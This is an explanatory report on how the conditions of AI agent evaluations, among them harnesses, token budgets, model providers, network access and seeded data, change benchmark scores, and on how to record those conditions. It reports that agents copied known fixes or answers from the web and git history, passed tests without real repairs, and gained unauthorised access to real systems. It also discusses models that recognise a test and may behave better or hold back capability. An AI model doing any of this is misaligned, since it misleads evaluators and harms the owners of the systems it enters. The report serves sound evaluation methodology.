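Other benchmarks show variation of roughly the same size. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, reports three runs for each of eight agents, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, yet it came first every time. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, so the total score can be steady even when many individual results change between runs.

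Small benchmarks also make agent scores harder to compare. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) tested two agent systems on 100 tasks each, with one attempt per task. One system completed 31% and the other 25%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 15 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish which system is better.

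Researchers at Princeton University looked at repetition task by task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on GAIA (165 tasks that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning) and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times. They calculate an outcome consistency:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

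Here p is the share of the five trials that succeeded. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1. Four successes out of five contribute 0.36, and three out of five only 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than an overall reliability index that includes consistency. With five trials, the formula slightly overstates consistency, because a task that the agent passes half the time in the long run would contribute 0.2 on average instead of 0. The published version of the study corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from.

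Two agents can have the same accuracy and very different consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this matters to a buyer because a company can plan to give the tasks an agent fails to somebody else only if the agent fails the same ones each time. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement, whereas the draft lists the number of trials as one setting among several.

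Rabanser and colleagues also deliberately changed the test conditions by making tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, changing the names and formats that the tools used, and rewriting the instructions in five equivalent ways. For each kind of change, they divided the accuracy under the change by the normal accuracy and capped the ratio at 1. Most models scored close to 1 with faulty tools and changed formats. The effect of rewording the instructions was more uneven, which is surprising because a failed tool call seems more serious. Because of the cap, the ratio can't show when a change improved accuracy. Each benchmark also had only one harness, so the same models might be more or less steady in another.

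### The harness

Published score differences between harnesses are often large. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, reports that changing the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

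Numbers like these usually come from one run per configuration, and some harnesses may be better connected to the benchmark than others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Most of that difference does not reflect how the two setups would compare in ordinary use.

Their own study includes a rerun with nothing changed, a control that the others lack. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they compared harnesses in pairs. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole 90% interval for the difference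 lay within ±5 points, so they could rule out a larger difference. The same kind of test would have strengthened Anthropic's claim about the range from 1× to 3×.

Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. Each harness limits the length of a single response. When the limit cut the model off, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode didn't, which probably explains OpenCode's lower scores. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

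Results for the same model also show how a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that an evaluator with only that run would have published as a harness effect. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

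Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much larger shifts in *Finding the Right Fit*, which tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 in a harness called OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra completed 31. In a leaner harness called PI, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38. They call this a reversal of the ranking, but scored only one run per configuration. By the textbook formula, the standard uncertainty of the difference between two such scores is nearly 9 percentage points, so Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is much harder to explain that way. The safer conclusion is that PI suits GPT far better than it suits Claude, at least on these tasks. Even that calls for some caution, because this is the most extreme contrast in a large table.

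A different harness doesn't always change the rankings. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long research and development tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order in three harness settings. Each model's best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035, while its average changed by up to 0.055, which suggests that the harness mainly affected how consistently the models performed. This finding doesn't contradict the others, because three models whose scores are far apart can keep their order despite fairly large harness effects.

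The evidence in *Harness-Bench* (2026) only partly supports Epoch AI's claim that harnesses matter most for weaker models. When 80% of the credit was enough to pass a task, models with lower average scores had scores that varied more across seven harnesses (a correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation). When passing required full credit, the pattern disappeared (+0.16).

### Token budgets, reasoning effort and time limits

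Evaluators usually cap the tokens (pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) that a model may read and write during a trial, because tokens cost money. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular raised these caps far above the usual level on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI says it ran too few repeats to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the finding may not extend beyond cyber tasks.

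The institute's researchers later covered more ground. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the typical published budget on five benchmarks with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
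| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The last two benchmarks are not strictly agent evaluations, because the model answers questions without tools.

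AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This figure differs from those in the table because it is measured from a different starting budget. Most of the improvement on Terminal-Bench comes before 7.3 million tokens, the upper end of what evaluators already use, and published budgets for that benchmark go down to about 0.9 million. So two evaluators could both use a "typical" budget and still get quite different scores.

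McFadyen and colleagues also let the agent submit up to 999 answers per trial and counted the trial as a success if any answer was correct. In half the trials, the agent learned whether each answer was right. Allowing repeated answers raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. People using the agent for real work usually have no answer key and have to pick one answer, so these scores are closer to what the agent could do with a perfect checker.

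Token budgets affect forecasts too. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models on cyber tasks, this is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models from the past year is also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI still tracks time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, because a constant cap lets it compare models and because without one the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The capped figure works well as a reference condition, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

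A bigger budget doesn't help on every benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, rose with spending. On a defensive benchmark that involves searching security logs, agents often spent the extra money on more queries after they had already missed the important clue.

There is less evidence on reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. Liu and Han switched thinking off for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the 45 hard tasks. The score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. These results are weak evidence, because 11 points is only five tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a set this small detects a 13-point difference about half the time. Comparing effort settings across products is harder still, because "high" in one harness may not allow as much thinking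 as "high" in another.

Time limits seem to matter less than one might expect, at least in the one direct check. Nine trials in OpenCode had reached the 96-minute limit, and six of those had failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit to ten hours, no trials timed out, but the number of successes changed by only one. A stricter limit could have a much larger effect. How long a trial takes also depends on the machine that serves the model. For the two models Liu and Han ran on their own hardware, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses, so they gave Claude Code more time. With equal limits, the score would have partly measured the speed of their server.

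### The company that serves the model

Epoch AI ran popular open models through different providers' online services, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests when traffic was high, returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed shorter responses than they advertised. One ignored the reasoning setting, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Such faults affected newer models more than established ones.

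Most of this testing used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, so it provides little evidence about agents. Epoch AI also deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers to show how providers complicate testing. It normally repeats such requests, so the differences are larger than a careful evaluator would publish. These faults could affect agents more, however, because an agent makes dozens of requests per trial and a truncated answer at step 5 can ruin the next 40 steps.

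Developers report that the programming interface, the format in which the harness sends its requests, also affects scores. Epoch AI quotes OpenAI as reporting a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and MiniMax as reporting a difference of 23 points on τ-bench with its own. Both companies benefit when people use their interfaces, and the 23-point difference is large enough that an independent check would be useful.

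### Why one correction does not fit every model

It would be convenient to measure each effect once and subtract it from then on, as laboratories do with the expansion of steel. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a standard statistical model that shows when this would work for harnesses:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average score, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the harness, γ is how well that model and harness suit each other, and ε is the variation between runs. If γ were always close to zero, an evaluator could subtract β and compare models across harnesses. The study ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and found that β and γ together account for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No harness was best for every model and task. The one-quarter figure depends on the choice of models,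 since adding a much stronger or weaker one would increase the share that α explains.

The other studies also suggest that γ is too large to ignore. On the larger SWE-bench set, Liu and Han rejected the hypothesis that OpenCode differed from the other harnesses by the same amount for all four models. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests whether agents follow banking rules, has weaker evidence of the same kind (p = 0.07). One of its four models was the most compliant when the harness included a reviewer, following the rules in 93.6% of cases, and the least compliant when it had to find the policy through a search tool, following them in 82.1%.

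Transcripts show some of the reasons. According to Li and colleagues, PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the trial ends. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limit on most commands and performs well with PI. A rule can also lower one model's score substantially while barely affecting another's. OpenHands stops a trial when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This ended 55 trials, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

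Likewise, subtracting Anthropic's 6 points from every score obtained without a memory cap would penalise a model whose code never needed the extra memory. Token budgets raise the same problem, because newer models make better use of large ones. Even a small change in wording can affect scores unevenly. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which the harness told it to continue. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, this raised the score by 1.4 to 7.3 points in four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but used more tokens. On Terminal-Bench the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

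The effects can also overlap, as those of a slow provider and a short time limit do, so adding up the figures above would not give a total uncertainty.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators can set most of these conditions, or at least choose among them, and can sometimes set the model's safeguards too. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI states this condition next to the result and adds that the result does not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

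An evaluator cannot directly set whether a model believes it is being tested, but can influence that belief through the details of the environment. A closed network, a company with no history and a file called "task_014" all suggest a test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and a model that believes this may behave differently. In a test of coding ability, it might concentrate on passing the hidden tests and neglect the quality of the code. In a test of dangerous skills or of honesty, it might behave better than it would with a real user, or hold back what it can do.

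Some developers count a model's remarks about being tested and report the counts in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. These counts are a lower limit at best, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, and it can also mistake real work for a test. Comparing trials with and without such remarks doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test, because the two groups differ in other ways. The model probably makes the remark more often on artificial or badly designed tasks, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

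A better experiment would compare scores on two versions of each task that differ only in realism. Realism is hard to isolate, though, because realistic details such as old emails and unrelated files also give the agent more to read. Telling the model that the situation is real adds an instruction, which it may not believe. For now, it is sensible to treat the agent's recognition of a test as part of the conditions, record the cues that could reveal the test and the agent's remarks about being tested, and be more cautious about applying the result to ordinary use when such remarks are common.

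### Sizes and strength of evidence

The table lists the effects with the clearest numbers. The ratings in the last column show how well each study's design separates the effect of the condition from chance and from other differences. A strong rating for one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

| Condition | Effect on the score | Benchmark | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and processor, 1× to 3× | Under 2 points, within noise | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Fairly strong: controlled experiment, mainly one model (Anthropic) |
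| Memory and processor, 1× to no cap | 6 points | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Fairly strong: same experiment |
| Memory, 1× to 5× | 1.54 points | SWE-bench, 227 problems | Fairly strong: ten samples per problem (Anthropic) |
| Repetition with nothing changed | 2.2 to 6.0 points between lowest and highest of ten runs | SWE-bench Verified | Strong: 60,000 trials (Bjarnason and colleagues) |
| Temperature | From almost nothing to 15 points, by model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | Fairly strong: ten runs per setting, three models (Bjarnason and colleagues) |
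| Harness, with reruns | Mostly within 5 points; 8 to 14 in some pairings | SWE-bench Verified | Fairly strong; weaker for the 14 points, which come from 45 tasks (Liu and Han) |
| Harness, single runs | Up to 27 points for one model | Terminal-Bench 4, 63 tasks | Moderate: large effect, no reruns (Li and colleagues) |
| Budget, 10 to 50 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only in this range | AISI's cyber tasks | Moderate: private tasks, few repeats (AISI) |
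| Budget beyond the typical level | 0.3 to 12 points | Five benchmarks | Moderate: varies greatly by model (McFadyen and colleagues) |
| Thinking switched off | −11 to +3 points, by harness | SWE-bench Verified, 45 tasks | Weak: one model (Liu and Han) |
| Time limit, 96 minutes to 10 hours | One task | SWE-bench Verified, 45 tasks | Weak: one model in one harness (Liu and Han) |
| Programming interface | Up to 23 points | τ-bench | Weak: a developer's own figure (Epoch AI) |
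| Time of day | Not measured | Coding benchmarks | Anecdotal (Anthropic) |

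## Recording the state of tools and environments

An evaluator can state only the conditions that somebody recorded at the time of the trial, because much of what the report should describe is gone by the time they write it. In the calendar repair, the harness deleted the virtual machine when the trial ended, and the package server has probably replaced its time-zone library since.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to monitor, control and record environmental conditions wherever they influence the validity of its results. For gauge blocks, this means keeping a thermometer in the comparator room and saving its readings. The laboratory's technical records must contain enough information to identify what affected the result and its uncertainty, and to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record observations when they make them. If they correct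 a record later, they must keep the original version and note the date, the change and who made it.

An agent evaluator often can't tell in advance which conditions will influence the result. Few people would have guessed that a harness's limit on the length of one response could lower a model's score by 8 or 9 points, as probably happened in Liu and Han's tests. But while a laboratory can't store its comparator room, an evaluator can store an exact copy of a virtual machine, which needs only some disk space.

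Calibration laboratories usually measure an instrument when it arrives (the *as found* reading) and again after adjusting it (the *as left* reading). When a laboratory has adjusted or repaired an instrument, ISO/IEC 17025 requires the certificate to include both readings if they are available. If a thermometer arrives reading 0.4 °C too high, the owner learns from the as left reading that it now works, and from the as found reading that measurements since the last calibration may be 0.4 °C too high.

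Agent evaluators need the same pair of records when they repair an environment. Suppose the evaluator of Model M discovers that some machines had 2 GB of memory instead of 4 GB. Correcting the setting fixes the problem for future scores, but someone also has to work out which published scores came from the faulty machines, and that is much harder if the evaluator has overwritten the old configuration.

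### One trial from start to finish

An agent's input is more than its prompt. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, also count the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment, such as its files, caches and mock services. Much of the recording therefore happens before the agent starts. For the calendar repair, the list could look like this:

| Before the trial | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
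|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot (a fixed version of the model), provider, reasoning and sampling settings | The provider moves the model's name to a new version |
| Harness | Commit (the identifier of an exact version of the code) and any edits since | Somebody changes the 10,000-character limit and forgets about it |
| Machine or container image | Digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents | A label such as "latest" points to a different image next month |
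| Packages | Versions of Python, the time-zone library and everything they depend on | An update fixes or breaks part of the task |
| Tools | Definitions as the model received them, and permissions | The file editor can change the tests in one run but not in another |
| Network | Addresses the machine may reach, and what happens to other requests | One evaluator runs the tasks online and another offline |
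| Credentials | Accounts and keys in the environment and what they allow, without the secrets themselves | A leftover key opens a service that was meant to be out of reach |
| Seeded data | Files, database entries and messages placed there in advance | A wrong entry makes the task impossible |
| Clock | Date, time zone, and whether the time is real | A test that uses today's date passes in June and fails in December |
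| Reset | New machine, restored copy or clean-up script | Files from one trial help or hinder the next |

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark, the harness and the model provider may each add instructions, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. Saving the first request exactly as the harness sent it avoids most of that reconstruction, although the provider may still add its own instructions.

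During the trial, the log should record every tool call and reply, with the time. If the harness cuts long outputs, the evaluator needs both the full output and the part that the model received. At step 14 of the calendar repair, the operating system killed the program's tests. The transcript may show only the word "Killed", so the evaluator also needs the exit code and the peak memory use. For the time-zone library that the agent downloaded at step 20, the log should include the version and a fingerprint of the file.

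Failures and retries can easily go unrecorded. When the provider rejects a request, the harness typically waits and resends it without informing the agent, but the wait may still count against a time limit. Recording tokens, cost and elapsed time for each trial makes such delays visible.

When the trial ends, the evaluator should save the changed files and, if there is room, a copy of the whole machine, because a later question about the grader may depend on a file that nobody thought to keep. The log should also record why the trial stopped. Model M's trial stopped at step 41, when it reported the calendar repair finished, but other trials end at the step limit, in a crash or with a refusal, and a result recorded only as "fail" doesn't show which of these happened. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rules and decision.

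Evaluators sometimes intervene as well, by restarting a stuck server, raising a limit halfway through or dropping trials that crashed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, includes a worked example in which the analysts remove incomplete runs before they look for patterns. That is sensible for their purpose but would be risky for a score, because if heavy test suites cause most of the crashes, dropping crashed trials removes many of the hardest attempts.

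Nobody can fill in these records afterwards. Salman and colleagues compared two agent systems, but their records for the main benchmark give only the systems' product names, without complete version information, model settings or details of each attempt. A smaller set of 23 prompts has much better records, but its success verdicts conflict with those from the main benchmark. Without details of the earlier attempts, it is hard to tell whether the difference came from the agents' performance or the grading.

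### Assumed, enforced and observed conditions

A laboratory might believe that its comparator room is at 20 °C because the room usually is, because somebody set the thermostat to 20 °C, or because a thermometer beside the blocks read between 19.9 and 20.1 °C throughout the measurement. A condition in an agent evaluation can likewise be *assumed*, *enforced* by a setting, or *observed* during the run. "No internet access" in a report could mean any of the three.

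The condition is only assumed if it rests on the benchmark's documentation, a supplier's word or a sentence in the prompt. Removing the agent's web search tool doesn't verify the condition if the agent still has a command line. Checking an assumption means asking who made the claim and how they knew.

A network restriction is enforced if a setting blocks the connection, preferably one that refuses everything except a short list of addresses. The evaluator should read the settings of the running container, because the configuration file shows only what somebody intended. The evaluator should then test the restriction from inside the container, using the same image and user account as the agent. A short script requests a web page by name, then by numerical address, then through the package server and any other permitted route. Every forbidden request should fail. The requests would also fail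 if the container had no program for downloading pages, so the evaluator should run the same script once with the network open to confirm that it succeeds, just as the check standard in the thermometer bath confirms that the measurement process works.

Partial blocks on internet access are harder to get right than complete ones. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that blocking GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, was trickier than expected. An agent can also get answers through a permitted package server. CAISI found an agent that installed the latest version of a library and read how its developers had fixed the bug the agent was meant to fix.

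The condition is observed if a log made at the edge of the environment covers every connection during the trial. OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, keeps such a log. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, it records network connections, the start and end of programs, decisions about file access and configuration changes. In NVIDIA's examples, entries for refused connections include a reason, and entries for network policy changes include a fingerprint of the new policy. An empty log can mean that no connections were made or that logging failed. To tell these apart, the evaluator can make one forbidden request at the start of each trial and another at the end, and check that both refusals appear in the log.

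The agent's transcript is weaker evidence, because a script can open a connection without printing anything. A log from the edge of the sandbox can also miss web searches, because some providers run them on their own servers. The evaluator therefore also has to switch that feature off or check the provider's usage records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that even detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence. One of its ten criteria for comparing logging methods is whether the log records what the agent was permitted to do as well as what it did.

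This is why observing a condition can't replace enforcing it. If the network was open and the log contains no connections, the evaluator knows that this agent made none in these trials, but another agent might make hundreds. A report could therefore say, "All outside connections were blocked. Test requests were refused at the start and end of every trial, and no other attempts were logged."

Other conditions work the same way:

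| Condition | Assumed | Enforced | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB of memory | The benchmark recommends it | Limit set on the container | Peak memory and killed programs in each trial |
| Python version | The task description names it | Image selected by its digest | Version number printed inside the container at the start |
| Model version | Name on the leaderboard | Dated snapshot named in every request | Model identifier in every reply |
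| Fresh machine for each trial | The harness is supposed to provide one | New machine created from a stored image | File fingerprints match before every trial |

The model identifier in the third row is a fairly weak observation because the provider supplies it and the evaluator cannot independently inspect the model behind it.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had run with internet access, although the prompts described the environment as a simulation without it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that supplied the environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and Anthropic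 discovered this only when it reviewed 141,006 runs after a separate incident at OpenAI.

In September the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which reports that the review had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, along with a fourth incident, from January 2026. So the connection had been open in at least some runs for about six months before anyone noticed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

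Judging by these reports, the condition was only assumed. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Reading transcripts months later was a poor substitute, since even the first large search missed some of the affected runs.

The false statement was also part of the agent's input. These runs tested a model that had an internet connection but had been told it had none, which differs from testing a model on a sealed network or one that has been told it is connected. Any scores would need a new description, and the runs would probably have to be repeated.

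An accurate record doesn't make a test safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these runs with a test at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

### Answers left within reach

An open connection can also raise scores, because many benchmark tasks have published solutions. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI searched its old logs for trials in which an agent exploited a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it worked in practice. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so several AI models reviewed each one, as CAISI explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The models had a list of known cheating methods, examples of what should and should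 not count, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the published figures include detections with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked every successful case by hand.

| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
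| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Produced the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman give these rates as lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. The rates are also averages across models that behaved differently. All five cases of passing the tests without a real repair came from o4-mini's 498 trials. They would raise that model's score by one percentage point and leave the others unchanged. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by looking up answers.

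"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its prompts had not told the models they couldn't look up Cybench answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents had internet access because they needed to install packages. The benchmark's documentation had no clear instruction about internet access, and CAISI had to read transcripts posted by other evaluators to learn that they ran the benchmark offline. CAISI has since taken its coding evaluations fully offline, but its cyber evaluations still allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

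Blocking the network does not help if the answer is already on the machine. CAISI once found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that the agents could read. SWE-bench had a larger leak of this kind. Its tasks are based on bugs that developers have since fixed, and each environment contains a copy of the project with its git history, the record of every change to the code. The benchmark's maintainers thought they had removed all changes made after the bug report, but some remained, including fixes that an agent could find and copy. In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a few trials but never at the official solution to its own task.

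The maintainers have removed the later history from their images, but evaluators who downloaded the old images still have the leak. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that this happened to Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. An evaluator who had recorded the image digest, and not just the benchmark's name, could discover that their image was out of date by comparing its digest with that of the corrected image.

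Jain had an AI model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. By its count, the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, mostly from the web but also from the git history. Jain then blocked both routes. The harness replaced each project's history with a single entry until grading, and a proxy refused all connections except to package servers. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

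Marking copied answers as failures can overcorrect by a wide margin. It would have cut Opus 4.8's score to about 32%, but the model still solved 73% of the tasks with both routes sealed.

Cursor promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, so it gains if people distrust public ones. Still, its own model's score fell the most in this comparison, which makes the result more credible. Some of the drop may reflect legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, and Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. The result differs strikingly from CAISI's 0.1%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and versions of SWE-bench. The safest conclusion is that a low rate for last year's models is poor evidence about the rate for this year's.

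Blocking access to the network and repository history can also change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 0.15 points higher than GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting when the agents had access to both, but 3.6 points lower when access was blocked.

Faulty seeded data has the opposite effect and lowers scores. In τ-bench Airline, an agent answers customers' requests by looking up and changing entries in an invented airline's database. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Eight had errors in the database or the grading, nine required actions that contradicted the airline's policy, and eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average rate at which 13 models completed a task in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search started from tasks that almost every agent failed, so a large rise was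 to be expected. Even so, anyone relying on the original scores would have blamed the agents for failures caused by mistakes in the test.

### Live websites and hosted models

The evaluator can't freeze a live website or a hosted model, because other people own them. There are several substitutes, but none fully replaces freezing the original.

An evaluator can *record replies* from a server and play them back. If Model M requests the newest time-zone library from the package server, a recording will return the same file every time. But the recording will have no reply if Model N requests something that Model M never did. The evaluator can let that request fail, which favours agents that behave like the one used for the recording, or pass it to the live server, which means conditions are no longer constant. Recordings also work poorly for services that agents change. After an agent cancels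 a flight, a recorded booking page would still show the flight.

A *mirror* is a saved copy of a whole site or package server as it was on a certain date. It can answer requests that nobody has made before, provided the answer is in the copy. Search engines, logins and payment pages rarely work in a mirror. As the mirror ages, scores stay comparable but become less relevant to people who use the current web. For the calendar repair, the mirror should be older than the published fix, or the agent could download the fix.

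A frozen environment can also combine things from different dates. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The image was built after the developers fixed the bug, so its copy of jq worked correctly. The agent couldn't reproduce the fault, concluded that a solution already existed and started looking for it. Setting the clock back to 2019 would not have restored the bug, and it would have made the machine reject secure websites' current certificates as not yet valid.

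*Timestamps* are the easiest substitute. The evaluator lets the agent use the live service and records the time of each request and a fingerprint of the reply. Nobody can repeat the trial exactly, but if two runs of the same test give different scores, the evaluator can see which pages had changed. Timestamps are useful even with a mirror, because they also show which requests bypassed it by mistake.

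Playing back a hosted model's recorded replies only repeats an old trial, which is useful for checking a corrected grader but produces no new evidence about the model. A dated snapshot of the model is better, though the evaluator has to trust the provider to keep it unchanged, and it gives little information about server load, numerical precision or safety filters. With an open model, the evaluator can store the model itself and run it later on the same hardware.

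When comparing two hosted models, it helps to alternate between them task by task. Testing Model M in October and Model N in November would mix the difference between the models with the effects of everything else that changed in between. Laboratories order their readings of gauge blocks in a similar way, so that slow temperature drift cancels out. Repeating a fixed set of reference tasks at intervals can reveal drift over longer periods.

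### What Inspect and similar tools log

Much of this recording is already automatic. Inspect is an open-source program for running AI evaluations, made by the UK AI Security Institute and used by CAISI among others. The fields listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* cover a good part of the list above:

- the commit of the evaluation's code, and whether it had unsaved changes;
- the model, its settings, and any switch to a substitute model during a trial;
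- the type of sandbox and its configuration file;
- limits on messages, tokens, time and cost, and which of them ended a trial;
- errors, retries, and changes of settings during the run, with who made them, when and why.

Inspect handles corrections in nearly the way ISO/IEC 17025 requires. UK AISI's *Log Files* gives the example of a bug in a model grader. The evaluator enters the corrected score with a name and a reason, and the log keeps the original score and all later versions. An evaluator can also mark a trial as invalid and explain why, and so can exclude a faulty trial without hiding it.

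The sandbox fields mostly provide evidence of enforcement. They record the chosen configuration, which may identify an image by a label that later points to a different image. The list of package versions covers the evaluation software, so the evaluator has to record separately what is installed inside the agent's container. A complete record of network connections must come from another tool, such as OpenShell or a logging proxy.

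By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, but the evaluator can turn on full recording. Under either setting, it keeps the request identifiers for several providers, except when it sends requests in batches. The evaluator can use these identifiers to ask the provider about a particular call.

Storage used to be a good reason to record less, because a harness typically resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, 60 steps put 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 portions of text in the log, of which only 60 are new. AISI says that newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress the rest, which makes the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

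The logging software can also fail. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for sandbox events that went missing from one task's log while another task was suppressing its own. Another fix stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript. Logs made before these fixes may therefore have gaps that a reader would mistake for inactivity. The version of the logging software belongs in the record for the same reason that a laboratory identifies the thermometer it used.
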